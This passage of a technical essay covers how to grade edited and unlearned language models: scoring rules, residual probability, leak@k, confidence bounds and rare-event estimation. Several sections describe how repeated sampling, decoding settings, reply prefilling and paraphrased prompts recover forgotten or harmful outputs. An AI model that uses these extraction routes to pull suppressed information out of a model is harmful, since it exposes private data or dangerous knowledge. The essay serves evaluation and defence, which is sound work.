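$$\text{Model A: } 0.45^2 + 0.40^2 + 5 \times 0.01^2 = 0.363$$

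$$\text{Model B: } 0.45^2 + 450 \times 0.001^2 = 0.203$$

The log score gives a tie because it depends only on the probability of the answer that occurred. Statisticians call such a rule local. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 result by Bernardo that, under some regularity conditions, every proper local rule is the log score multiplied by a constant, plus a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. An evaluator who also wants to grade the probabilities of the other answers needs a proper rule that isn't local.

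The Brier score uses the probabilities of the wrong answers. It squares each one, so one large wrong probability adds more to the loss than many small ones with the same total. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, describe this as a preference for spreading wrong probability evenly rather than concentrating it on a single wrong answer. Model B spreads its remaining 0.45 evenly, so its loss is only slightly above 0.2025, the minimum for any model that gives Rome 0.55.

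The two rules can also rank a pair of models in opposite orders. If Model A moves 0.01 of probability from Paris to Rome, its log loss falls to 0.580, which is better than Model B's 0.598. Its Brier loss is 0.346, still far worse than Model B's 0.203. A developer who selected editors by log loss would choose Model A, which still gives Paris a probability of 0.39.

But the Brier score doesn't depend on which wrong answer gets the probability. Consider a Model C that gives Rome 0.55, London 0.40, and 0.01 each to Paris and four other cities. Its Brier loss is 0.363, the same as Model A's, although Paris is forty times less probable. Gneiting and Raftery call such rules symmetric, since relabelling the answers leaves the score unchanged. A developer trying to correct a fact might object to London as much as to Paris. But for a developer trying to remove a private address, Model C is much better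 than Model A, despite the equal Brier loss.

The log loss and the Brier loss each put an upper limit on the old answer's probability. The log loss gives the new answer's probability, $p$, so the old answer can have at most $1 - p$. The Brier loss, $S$, limits the old answer's probability to $\sqrt{S/2}$, because $S$ includes both the square of that probability and $(1 - p)^2$, which is at least as large. An evaluator who has both losses can subtract $(1 - p)^2$ from $S$, leaving the sum of the squared probabilities of all the wrong answers. No wrong answer, including the old one, can have a probability above the square root of that sum.

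| What the evaluator reports | Probability of Paris in Model A | Probability of Paris in Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A pass on the top-token test | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| Log loss against Rome | at most 0.45 | at most 0.45 |
| Brier loss against Rome | at most 0.426 | at most 0.319 |
| Both losses | at most 0.401 | at most 0.021 |
| The probability of Paris | 0.40 | 0.001 |

Together, the two losses show that no wrong answer in Model B has a probability above about 2%. This limit is useful when the evaluator doesn't know every form the old answer could take. But the actual probability of Paris is twenty times lower than this limit, and the evaluator could have read it directly from the distribution already needed to compute the two losses.

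### Very small probabilities

The Brier score is even less informative about rare answers. Suppose further training cuts Model B's probability of Paris from 0.001 to 0.0001 and spreads the difference evenly over the other 449 wrong answers, leaving Rome at 0.55. Paris will now turn up about once in 10,000 sampled answers instead of once in 1,000, which matters a great deal if the old answer is dangerous.

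The log loss against Rome doesn't change. The Brier loss moves in the wrong direction, rising by less than one millionth, because the sum of squares is smallest when all the wrong answers are equally probable, and pushing Paris below the rest makes them slightly unequal.

An evaluator could try to fix the Brier score by multiplying the old answer's term by a weight. This is a simple example of tailoring a proper score to outcomes of particular interest, for which Waghmare and Ziegel mention many proposals. The score stays strictly proper for any positive weight, because each term separately has its lowest expected value at the true probability. With a weight of 10 on Paris, Model A's loss rises to 1.803, Model C's is 0.364 and Model B's is still 0.203, so A and C no longer tie. However, the term still squares the probability, so at a probability of 0.001 even the weighted term is only 0.00001.

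The better remedy is to report residual probability separately, on a logarithmic scale, which remains informative however small the probability gets. The value of $-\log P(\text{Paris})$ is 0.92 in Model A, 6.91 in Model B and 9.21 in Model B after the further training. Every tenfold reduction in probability adds 2.30. This is the log score formula applied to the old answer, which the developer doesn't want, so a higher value means only that the old answer has become less likely and doesn't grade the model against the truth.

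Residual probability also cannot replace a scoring rule. A model that answers every question with gibberish has almost no residual probability, but it would score poorly under a scoring rule applied to the new answer.

### Estimating the Brier score from samples

These calculations need the model's probabilities, but some providers return only text, so an evaluator has to estimate the scores from samples. The log score is hard to estimate this way because if the correct answer never appears in the samples, its estimated probability is zero and its log loss is infinite. The Brier score stays finite, and an evaluator can estimate it without bias from two samples.

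Shao and colleagues needed such a method for a language model of their own that predicts several tokens at once as a vector and never computes explicit probabilities. They write the Brier score as a reward, equal to one minus the loss used above:

$$\text{Brier}(P, y) = 2P(y) - \sum_x P(x)^2$$

The sum on the right is the probability that two independent samples from the model are identical, so Shao and colleagues need only two samples for an unbiased estimate. Let $k$ be the number of samples, out of the two, that match the correct answer $y$. Let $s$ be 1 if the two samples are identical and 0 if they differ. The estimate is

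$$\widehat{\text{Brier}} = k - s$$

Converted back to a loss, the result for each pair of samples is 0 if at least one sample is the correct answer, 1 if the samples are two different wrong answers, and 2 if they are the same wrong answer. Two samples from Model A are the same wrong answer with probability 0.1605 and different wrong answers with probability 0.042. The expected loss is $2 \times 0.1605 + 0.042 = 0.363$, which matches the exact figure.

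One pair provides very little information, so an evaluator has to average over many. With 100 pairs from each model, the standard error would be about 0.07 for Model A and 0.04 for Model B, which is barely small enough to tell the models apart. With 1,000 pairs from each, the standard errors would fall to about 0.02 and 0.01.

The evaluator can get more out of the same samples by comparing every sample with every other. Waghmare and Ziegel give an unbiased estimator of this kind for a family of rules called kernel scores, to which the Brier score belongs. For $m$ samples in which answer $j$ appears $c_j$ times and the correct answer appears $k$ times, the estimated Brier loss is

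$$1 - \frac{2k}{m} + \frac{\sum_j c_j(c_j - 1)}{m(m - 1)}$$

If 100 samples from Model A contained Rome 55 times, Paris 40 times and five other cities once each, the estimate would be 0.358.

For answers longer than one token, Shao and colleagues treat a run of $n$ tokens as a single outcome. Their summary measure, BrierLM, is the geometric mean of the scores for runs of one to four tokens, multiplied by 100. A complete answer can also be treated as a single outcome, so the evaluator doesn't have to list every answer the model might give. But answers must match exactly, so "Rome" and "Rome, Italy" count as different outcomes unless the evaluator groups them first.

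In tests on conventional models at different stages of training, BrierLM tracked cross-entropy almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.966. This is good evidence that the sampling method works as a measure of general language ability, but it doesn't show that the two scores agree about edited models, where the developer has deliberately changed the probabilities. Models A and B have the same log loss but very different Brier losses.

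Sampling at a low temperature or with top-p changes the distribution the samples come from, so the estimate applies to the altered distribution instead of the model's own.

The samples also directly estimate residual probability. In the example, 40 of the 100 answers were Paris. But 100 samples from Model B would have about a 90% chance of not including Paris, so a batch of that size is too small to distinguish a probability of 0.001 from zero.

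### Scoring rules in research on edits

Some steering research already uses the Brier score. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) train a small network to predict, from a model's activations, how far each option's probability in a multiple-choice question is from its ideal value of one or zero. They then shift the probabilities by the predicted amount. They describe the Brier score as a proper scoring rule, derive their method from it, and report it alongside accuracy and negative log-likelihood. On two of their benchmarks, CORAL had the lowest Brier score of the methods they compared for all three models.

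*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) plots the Brier score against steering strength for an activation direction associated with overconfidence. The score improved at first as steering became stronger, but in most settings it eventually levelled off or got worse. The score is computed from the confidence the model expresses in words, not from its next-token distribution.

Both papers measure how well a model's confidence matches its correctness, not how much of an unwanted behaviour remains. Grading edits with a named proper scoring rule does not appear to be an established practice in knowledge editing or unlearning in 2025 or 2026. Researchers in these fields use probabilities, log-likelihoods and KL divergence, but the theory of which of these make sound grades comes from statistics. Forecasting research has adopted that theory more readily. For example, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses the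 Brier score to grade language models' predictions of real events.

Editing papers often already include the quantities needed for a scoring rule. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes the pairwise test as a comparison of two cross-entropies, one for the old fact and one for the new. These provide a log score for the new answer and a measure of the probability remaining on the old one, but the evaluator then reduces them to a yes or no.

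*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, at 57 checkpoints of an edited model to check that the model's general ability has held steady. The paper also tracks expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, but this is not a proper scoring rule. In the Eiffel Tower example, a model that always gave its top answer a confidence of 70% would have no calibration error, even if it gave the remaining 30% to "Berlin" instead of "France". The unlearning results in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) include ROUGE-L, which measures how much the generated text overlaps with the original answer and uses no probabilities.

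Qiu and colleagues come closest to editing with a scoring rule. Their editor, SoftEdit, takes a set of plausible answers and the share of people who gave each one, and trains the model to reproduce those shares. Part of its loss is the KL divergence between the human shares and the model's probabilities for the first token of each answer. This divergence corresponds to the log score, so it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the human shares. A second part of the loss trains the model to finish each answer correctly after starting it. The researchers treat ordinary editing as the special case in which one answer has a share of 100%.

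Many editing and unlearning papers average the log loss over tokens, which creates a further problem. The log score of a complete answer is the sum of its tokens' log losses. Dividing that sum by the number of tokens makes the rule improper, because its expected value is then lowest when $P(y)$ is proportional to $Q(y)$ divided by the length of $y$. For example, if a one-token answer and a four-token answer are each correct half the time, a model gets the best expected score under the averaged rule by giving them probabilities of 80% and 20%.

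The same averaging can make residual probability look much larger than it is. *SALAD* (2025), which tests unlearning on models that help design computer hardware, measures what remains of a forgotten answer as $P(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. A value of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of about 1% for a complete 20-token answer, but 80% for a one-token answer. An evaluator who wants to know how often the model will produce the full old answer needs the unaveraged probability. Because of this averaging, the pairwise test that Yang and colleagues use for FisherEdit is not a proper score and does not compare how often the two answers would appear.

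## How residual probability reaches the user

People who use an edited model see its answers, not its probabilities. How often they see the old answer depends on the probability the model gives it, how many times they ask, and how the decoding settings change the distribution before sampling.

### Repeated queries

Suppose each answer is an independent draw and the old answer has probability $p$. One draw misses it with probability $1-p$, and $k$ draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

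$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Models A and B from the earlier sections both have "Rome" as their top answer. Model A still gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40, and Model B gives it 0.001.

| Draws | Chance that Model A gives "Paris" at least once | Chance that Model B does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 92% | 0.5% |
| 20 | above 99.99% | 2.0% |
| 100 | above 99.99% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | above 99.99% | 63% |

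Model A is more likely than not to leak by the second draw. Model B takes about 700 draws to reach even odds.

The draws can come from different people and different prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give the chance of at least one leak across $n$ queries with leak probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ as $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. They found that this combined risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the behaviour. If a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, it produces one bad answer a day on average and has a 63% chance of producing at least one on any given day.

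Safety-trained models show the same effect. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five such models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, and took one greedy answer and 10,000 sampled answers per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them over 10,000 samples. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% under greedy decoding but reached 63.9% with sampling, so greedy decoding alone would not have revealed the difference between the two models.

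Some of that increase may come from the grader. Angell and colleagues used a language model to decide which answers were harmful, and its mistakes accumulate over repeated samples, as leaks do. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of safe requests if each request were sampled 10,000 times.

A leak also does more damage when the person asking can recognise it. Twenty draws from Model A would contain Rome about eleven times and Paris about eight, so anyone could see that Paris is the main alternative. A thousand draws from Model B would contain Paris about once, along with hundreds of other places that each appear about as often, so someone who didn't already know the answer would learn almost nothing. But if the old answer is a password, an attacker can try every candidate, so the password only has to appear once.

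### Decoding settings

The $p$ in the formula is the probability after the decoding settings are applied. In Model A, these settings can remove Paris completely or make it more likely.

With a top-p of 0.5, every answer is Rome, because Rome's probability of 0.55 already exceeds the threshold. With a top-p of 0.9, the model can also choose Paris. The five other cities are excluded, which raises Paris's probability from 0.40 to $0.40/0.95 = 0.42$. A developer who chose this setting to cut off unlikely answers would make the leak slightly more common.

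Temperature works more gradually. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits double, which squares the probabilities before the softmax rescales them:

$$\frac{0.40^2}{0.55^2 + 0.40^2 + 5 \times 0.01^2} = 0.35$$

Low temperature suppresses the old answer well only when that answer is already much less probable than the top answer. Even at a temperature of 0.2, Paris keeps a probability of 0.17, and twenty draws would include it at least once 97.5% of the time. In Model B, by contrast, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the probability of Paris from 0.001 to about 0.000003.

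A developer could set top-p low enough to exclude an old answer, but a slight increase can bring it back. In Model A, Paris has no chance of being sampled at a top-p of 0.55 and a 42% chance just above it. Some providers let customers choose sampling settings, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose them too.

### From one token to a whole answer

Most secrets are longer than one token, and the probability of a whole secret is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Later tokens often become likely once the earlier ones have appeared, so a long secret may not be safe even if each of its tokens is fairly unlikely on its own.

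Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of the first token of a six-token secret to 0.02, but each later token still has a probability of 0.95 once the earlier ones are in place. Greedy decoding never produces the secret because it never picks the first token. Sampling produces the whole secret with probability $0.02 \times 0.95^5$, or about 1.5%, and the chance of it appearing at least once in twenty samples is about 27%. If unlearning had reduced all six tokens to 0.02, the probability of producing the secret in a single sample would be below one in ten billion.

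In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) observed this pattern in a model trained to forget news articles from MUSE. One fact it was trained to forget was the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50. In the sampled answers that leaked the price, the "4" after the pound sign had an average probability of 0.18. The average rose to 0.64 and then 0.86 for later tokens in the price. These averages come from only two leaked answers, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how common it is.

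The same pattern helps an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's reply, which some interfaces allow. In the invented example, supplying the first token would raise the chance of getting the rest from 1.5% to 77%.

Wording matters too. An evaluator who reads off the probability of "Paris" gets the probability of one continuation, but the model could also reveal the old answer by writing "the French capital" or by starting with "It stands in". The probability that users care about is the total over every answer that gives the information away:

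$$P(\text{leak} \mid x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, h(y)$$

Here $h(y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ reveals the information and 0 if it doesn't. Jones and colleagues tracked a model's probability of writing one particular sentence about making chlorine gas. Their measure did not count the same instructions in a different word order, which were just as harmful. A single token's probability can also overstate the leak, since "Paris" may be the start of "Paris, Texas".

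An evaluator can sample answers, judge each one and measure the share that leak, since nobody can list every revealing answer. This covers every wording the judge recognises. The exact probability of one known wording gives a minimum for the total probability of a leak, because the total can't be lower than any of its parts, and sampling can supply a maximum.

### Upper bounds on leakage

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) shows how to calculate such a maximum, using what it describes as the first formal probabilistic framework for evaluating language models. The evaluator samples $n$ answers to a question, scores how much each one leaks, and computes an upper bound that holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$, without assumptions about the shape of the model's distribution.

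When each answer either leaks or doesn't, they use the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard confidence limit from 1934. If $S_n$ of the $n$ answers leak, it is

$$M_{\text{bin}} = B(1-\alpha;\; S_n + 1,\; n - S_n)$$

where $B(q; a, b)$ is the $q$-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. In plain terms, it is the leak probability at which seeing $S_n$ leaks or fewer would have a chance of exactly $\alpha$. Any higher leak probability would make so few leaks even less likely.

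For graded scores between 0 and 1, such as the overlap between an answer and the original text, they use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Let $F_n(x)$ be the share of sampled answers with a score of at most $x$. The probability that the next answer scores above $x$ is then no more than

$$M_{\text{gen}}(x) = 1 - F_n(x) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

The DKW bound holds for every threshold $x$ at once, but this makes it looser than a bound for a single threshold. Scholten and colleagues used 1,024 samples per question and $\alpha = 0.01$, which makes the square root 0.047, so the DKW bound would be 4.7% even if no answer scored above the threshold. In the same case, the Clopper-Pearson bound would be about 0.45%. An evaluator who cares about only one threshold, fixed in advance, can get a tighter bound by recording whether each score exceeds it and using Clopper-Pearson.

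Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Greedy decoding produced no leaks, but with sampling, the upper bound on leakage exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions.

The 38% of questions with a bound above 10% did not necessarily leak that often, because the bound is the highest leak rate that fits the samples and the true rate is probably lower. A high bound would mean little with very few samples, since even 20 answers with no leaks give a bound of 21% at the same confidence level. But with 1,024 samples, a bound above 10% requires about 80 leaking answers, or an observed rate of about 8%. So the greedy test missed frequent leaks on those questions, unless many of the keyword matches were lucky guesses.

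On TOFU, the contrast with greedy decoding was weaker. For gradient ascent and gradient difference, the mean score over sampled answers matched the greedy score. Scholten and colleagues point out that the sampled scores nevertheless varied considerably for both methods. For use during development, they propose a summary score equal to the mean plus two standard deviations.

They also tried to reduce the spread by adding a term to the training loss that lowers the entropy of the next-token distribution on forget-set questions, so that the model concentrates its probability on fewer answers. In their tests on Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, leakage varied less between sampled answers, but a concentrated distribution is safe only if the answer it concentrates on is harmless.

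### Why the average can hide leaks

Reisizadeh and colleagues' results on TOFU help explain how the average leak rate can stay the same while results on individual questions change a lot. They tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after unlearning with NPO, using a small classifier to judge whether each answer implied the correct one. The model leaked on 19% of the 400 forget-set questions under greedy decoding and an average of 20.5% under plain sampling, so sampling seemed to make almost no difference.

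But the average leak rate rose from zero to 10.7% on questions that had been safe under greedy decoding. On questions that had leaked, it fell from 100% to 62.4%, because sampling sometimes picked a wrong answer instead. The two changes nearly cancelled out. The fall offers little protection against someone who asks repeatedly, since a question that leaks 62% of the time will usually leak within a few tries.

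The choice of score also affects the TOFU results. TOFU's reference answers are full sentences, and Scholten and colleagues graded by word overlap. Reisizadeh and colleagues give the example of an invented author who writes historical fiction. An answer that named the wrong genre but otherwise matched the reference scored 0.8 out of 1 for overlap, while their classifier correctly gave it zero.

### The most revealing of k answers

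To measure what a persistent user could get, Reisizadeh and colleagues proposed leak@k, the expected leakage score of the most revealing of $k$ sampled answers:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

where $S_j$ is the score of answer $j$. When the score is a yes or no, this equals $1-(1-p)^k$ for each question.

The simplest way to estimate it is to draw $k$ answers and keep the highest score, but the result varies a lot from one batch to the next. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead drew $n = 200$ answers per prompt and averaged the highest score over every possible group of $k$ answers from the 200. If $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th lowest score, their estimate simplifies to

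$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{j-1}{k-1}\, s_{(j)}$$

The coefficient of each score is the number of groups in which that score is the highest. The estimate is unbiased and never has a higher variance than the simple method.

For one question, a single leak among the 200 answers still raises leak@128 from 0 to 0.64, because a random group of 128 has a 64% chance of including that answer. Averaging over 400 questions reduces this variation. In 25 repetitions of the evaluation for one model, the standard deviation was only 0.007 at $k = 128$.

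These are the TOFU results at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cut-off:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| NPO with entropy term | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.655 | 0.764 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
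| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.602 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

BLUR-NPO and LoUK are existing unlearning methods, and RULE-GradDiff is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own. Scholten and colleagues proposed the entropy term. It gave no protection here, although the model was different and the table doesn't include the automatic temperature reduction they combined with it.

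NPO's score rises from 0.206 to 0.745, but much more slowly than it would if every question had the same leak probability. If that probability were 0.206, the formula would give a leak@16 of 0.975, but the measured value is 0.558. The leak probability must therefore vary between questions, with some leaking the answer almost immediately and others going more than a hundred draws without leaking it. An evaluator should therefore apply $1-(1-p)^k$ to each question separately and then average the results, because applying it to the average leak rate overstates how many questions leak.

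The ranking can also depend on $k$. LoUK leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO on a single draw but more at 128 draws, so a developer comparing the two needs to know how many times an attacker could query the model.

The retrained model never saw the forgotten authors, but its leak@k still rises from 0.169 to 0.622 because some correct answers are easy to guess. Zero is therefore not the natural target for leak@k.

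RULE-GradDiff scores only 0.041, far below even that. RULE repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning, finds the ones that leak, and adds them to the forget set before the next round of training. This targets the alternative wordings that a fixed forget set leaves out. The average score on the retain set didn't fall; it was 0.369 before unlearning and 0.397 after. However, RULE trains on the same TOFU questions that the evaluation uses, and it selects leaked answers with the same kind of automatic score that later grades the model. Its result is therefore weaker evidence about questions in new wordings.

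The gains were smaller on MUSE's news articles, where the score was word overlap with short reference answers. Scores for a version of RULE built on NPO rose from 0.15 at $k = 1$ to 0.68 at $k = 128$, while scores for NPO rose from 0.23 to 0.94. In one example, the forgotten fact was the new number of a Polish bus route, 669. The NPO model's greedy answer was an irrelevant sentence about debris, but the worst of 64 samples began with "669".

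### Top-p, temperature and multiple choice

Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the tests with different decoding settings and found that top-p mattered more than temperature. On TOFU, leakage stayed almost constant as $k$ grew with a top-p of 0.2 and a temperature of 1, but rose clearly with a top-p of 1 and a temperature of 0.2. On the news articles, both settings affected leakage, but top-p had the larger effect.

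At a top-p of 0.2, the model has only one token to choose from whenever its leading token has a probability of at least 20%, which is usually the case in a short factual answer. Most draws therefore probably repeat the greedy answer, so asking again gains little. Few products are likely to use such a low value, because it removes most of the variety that sampling is meant to provide. Scholten and colleagues found leaks at a top-p of 0.9.

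Results on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions show a limit of leak@k. The chance of choosing the correct letter at least once rose with $k$ for a model unlearned with RMU, but stayed at 26% for every $k$ and decoding setting for a model unlearned with NPO, which looks like excellent resistance to repeated queries.

A model that knew nothing and picked letters at random would score higher with more draws, and would include the correct letter in eight draws 90% of the time. The NPO model's score stayed flat at 26%, which means that it gave practically the same letter every time and that this letter was right about as often as chance. Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute this to excessive forgetting. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. When they removed the options and asked for a written answer, it produced gibberish.

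The RMU model's written answers revealed more under high-randomness sampling, as judged by a language model. In one case, the RMU model picked a wrong option, but its explanation contained information from the correct one. Written answers are therefore a better test of repeated leakage than multiple-choice questions, where guessing alone could raise the score.

### How many clean samples are enough

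Suppose an evaluator samples $n$ answers and finds no leak. The Clopper-Pearson bound then simplifies to

$$p \le 1 - \alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}$$

At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/0.05)$ is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about $3/n$.

| Clean draws | 95% upper bound on the leak probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

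Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question. Even if none of the 200 contains the old answer, the model could still give it 1.5% of the time. If a million users asked that question, up to 15,000 of them could see the old answer. If 30,000 samples didn't contain it, that number would fall to 100, which could still be too many if the old answer is someone's home address.

These figures apply to one question. TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions, and if an evaluator gives each a separate 95% bound, as many as twenty of the true leak rates could be above their bounds. A simple way to make all 400 bounds hold at once is to divide $\alpha$ by 400, which raises the bound for 200 clean draws from 1.5% to 4.4%.

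Generating and scoring many answers also takes a lot of computing time. Reisizadeh and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to generate 80,000 TOFU answers and another 30 to score them. At that speed, 30,000 answers to each of the 400 questions would take about 25 hours to generate and 75 hours to score. This is feasible for a small model and short answers, but much less so for a large model and long answers.

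More samples also can't make up for a narrow set of prompts. The bound applies to one wording of the question under one set of decoding settings, and it doesn't cover knowledge that never appears in sampled answers.

### Estimating rare leaks with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples by drawing them from a different model. They steer the original model so that it gives harmful answers much more often, and then correct for the change. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the model that did:

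$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_i \mid x)}{P_{\text{sampled}}(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

This technique is called importance sampling. If the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 draws and the steered model gives one once in ten, 500 samples from the steered model would contain about 50 harmful answers. With a weight of about 0.001 each, they would give an estimate of $50 \times 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001$, which matches the original model's rate. Five hundred draws from the original model would probably contain no harmful answers and would support only an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate.

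The weights become very uneven if the two models differ too much, so Angell and colleagues blend the steered model with the original or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to steer and blend. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples.

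The method requires a reliable judge and access to the model's weights. It gives an estimate instead of a guaranteed bound, and the estimate can be far too low if the steered model rarely produces the kind of leak that the original would. Some estimates, including one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$, are too small to confirm with 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues tested harmful answers, flattery and invented facts, but not unlearned knowledge. To use the method on an unlearned fact, an evaluator would have to find a direction that makes the model more likely to recall it.

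They also found that the wording of a request can matter more than the number of answers sampled. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to break the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B's probability of giving a harmful answer was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the paraphrase most likely to produce one. Even a precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of what users will encounter.

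Changes in wording can also bring back an old answer in a product that decodes greedily. How often this happens depends on how often a prompt makes the old answer the top token. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They generated random prompts from eight simple recipes, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often a chosen token would be the top token. The true frequencies, which they measured with about 4 billion prompts per recipe, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

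Importance sampling, which searched for prompts that brought out the token and then corrected for the search, worked best. Fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating to rare cases did less well but still beat ordinary sampling. The models had at most four layers, every prompt consisted of independently chosen tokens, and the target was always a single token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one specific token could filter it out.

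Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same small models and found that, for the rarest tokens, the winning methods often failed to find any prompt that produced the token, so they estimated its probability as exactly zero. An evaluator could easily mistake that estimate for proof of safety.

An alternative method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be reached through six stages, each with a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the internal activations that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and raises the threshold. The estimate is the product of the stage probabilities.

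To compare methods that sometimes return zero, Parulekar and Liu needed a new scoring rule, since the one that Wu and Hilton used becomes infinite at zero. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $\hat{q}$, their penalty is

$$\int_q^{\hat{q}} (t - q)(t + \varepsilon)^{-a}\, dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite, and a larger $a$ penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The rule is strictly proper. With roughly equal penalties, the new method did best on two of the three models and about tied on the third. With heavy penalties for underestimates, the older extrapolation method did best because it tends to overestimate. When the claim is that a model has lost knowledge, an underestimate is the more dangerous error, so a method that tends to overestimate may be the better choice even if it is less accurate.

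To estimate the risk of a large deployment from a small test, Jones and colleagues measure the leak probability of each query in a test set and use the ten highest to extrapolate to the highest probability that a much larger set would contain. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict events such as record floods. They transform each probability $p$ into $-\log(-\log p)$. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given transformed value falls roughly in a straight line, which they extend to estimate the maximum for the larger set.

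When the method used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller test that sampled answers and checked them for keywords, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would produce a leak more than half the time.

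The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who adjusts each question after seeing the last answer breaks that assumption.

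## What the distribution should be after an edit

Whether a leak rate of 17% is a failure depends on what the rate should have been. Scoring rules have the same problem, because they give the best expected score to the true distribution, and for an edited model someone first has to decide what that distribution is. The right choice differs for unlearning, knowledge editing and steering.

### Retraining as the standard for unlearning

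For unlearning, researchers usually take the reference distribution from a model trained on the same data minus the forget set. If $D$ is the full training data and $D_f$ the forget set, the unlearned model should satisfy

$$p_{\text{unlearned}}(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x,\, D \setminus D_f)$$

for every prompt $x$ and answer $y$. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, call this the gold standard. It suits a deletion request, because a person who withdraws their data is asking for a model that never had it.

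Matching a model retrained without the target data is a less suitable goal for dangerous knowledge. A model that never saw a set of virology papers might still work out some of their contents from textbooks. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", holds that unlearning should not suppress a capability that the retrained model has. That is reasonable as a definition, but a developer who wants to keep people from building weapons has good reason to suppress the capability below the retrained model's level. The developer should then claim a maximum leak rate instead of successful unlearning.

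Retraining also doesn't produce one fixed distribution. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to nine small open models from five families. They built each reference by replaying the same training without the facts to be forgotten, and rebuilt some of the references independently. In the median family, nine facts in ten shifted by no more than 0.93 nats (natural-log units), a factor of about 2.5 in probability. In the noisiest family the figure was 2.92 nats, a factor of about 19. An evaluator can't attribute a gap to the unlearning method if it is smaller than the difference between two retrainings.

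*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that models that learned the same data in different orders diverge within a few steps of the same unlearning procedure, so no procedure that ignores the training order can guarantee a match with the retrained model. The paper concludes that aiming for such a match is ill-posed. This seems too strong if the aim is measurement, since an evaluator can still check how far a particular model ended up from a retrained one.

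### Truth ratio and forget quality

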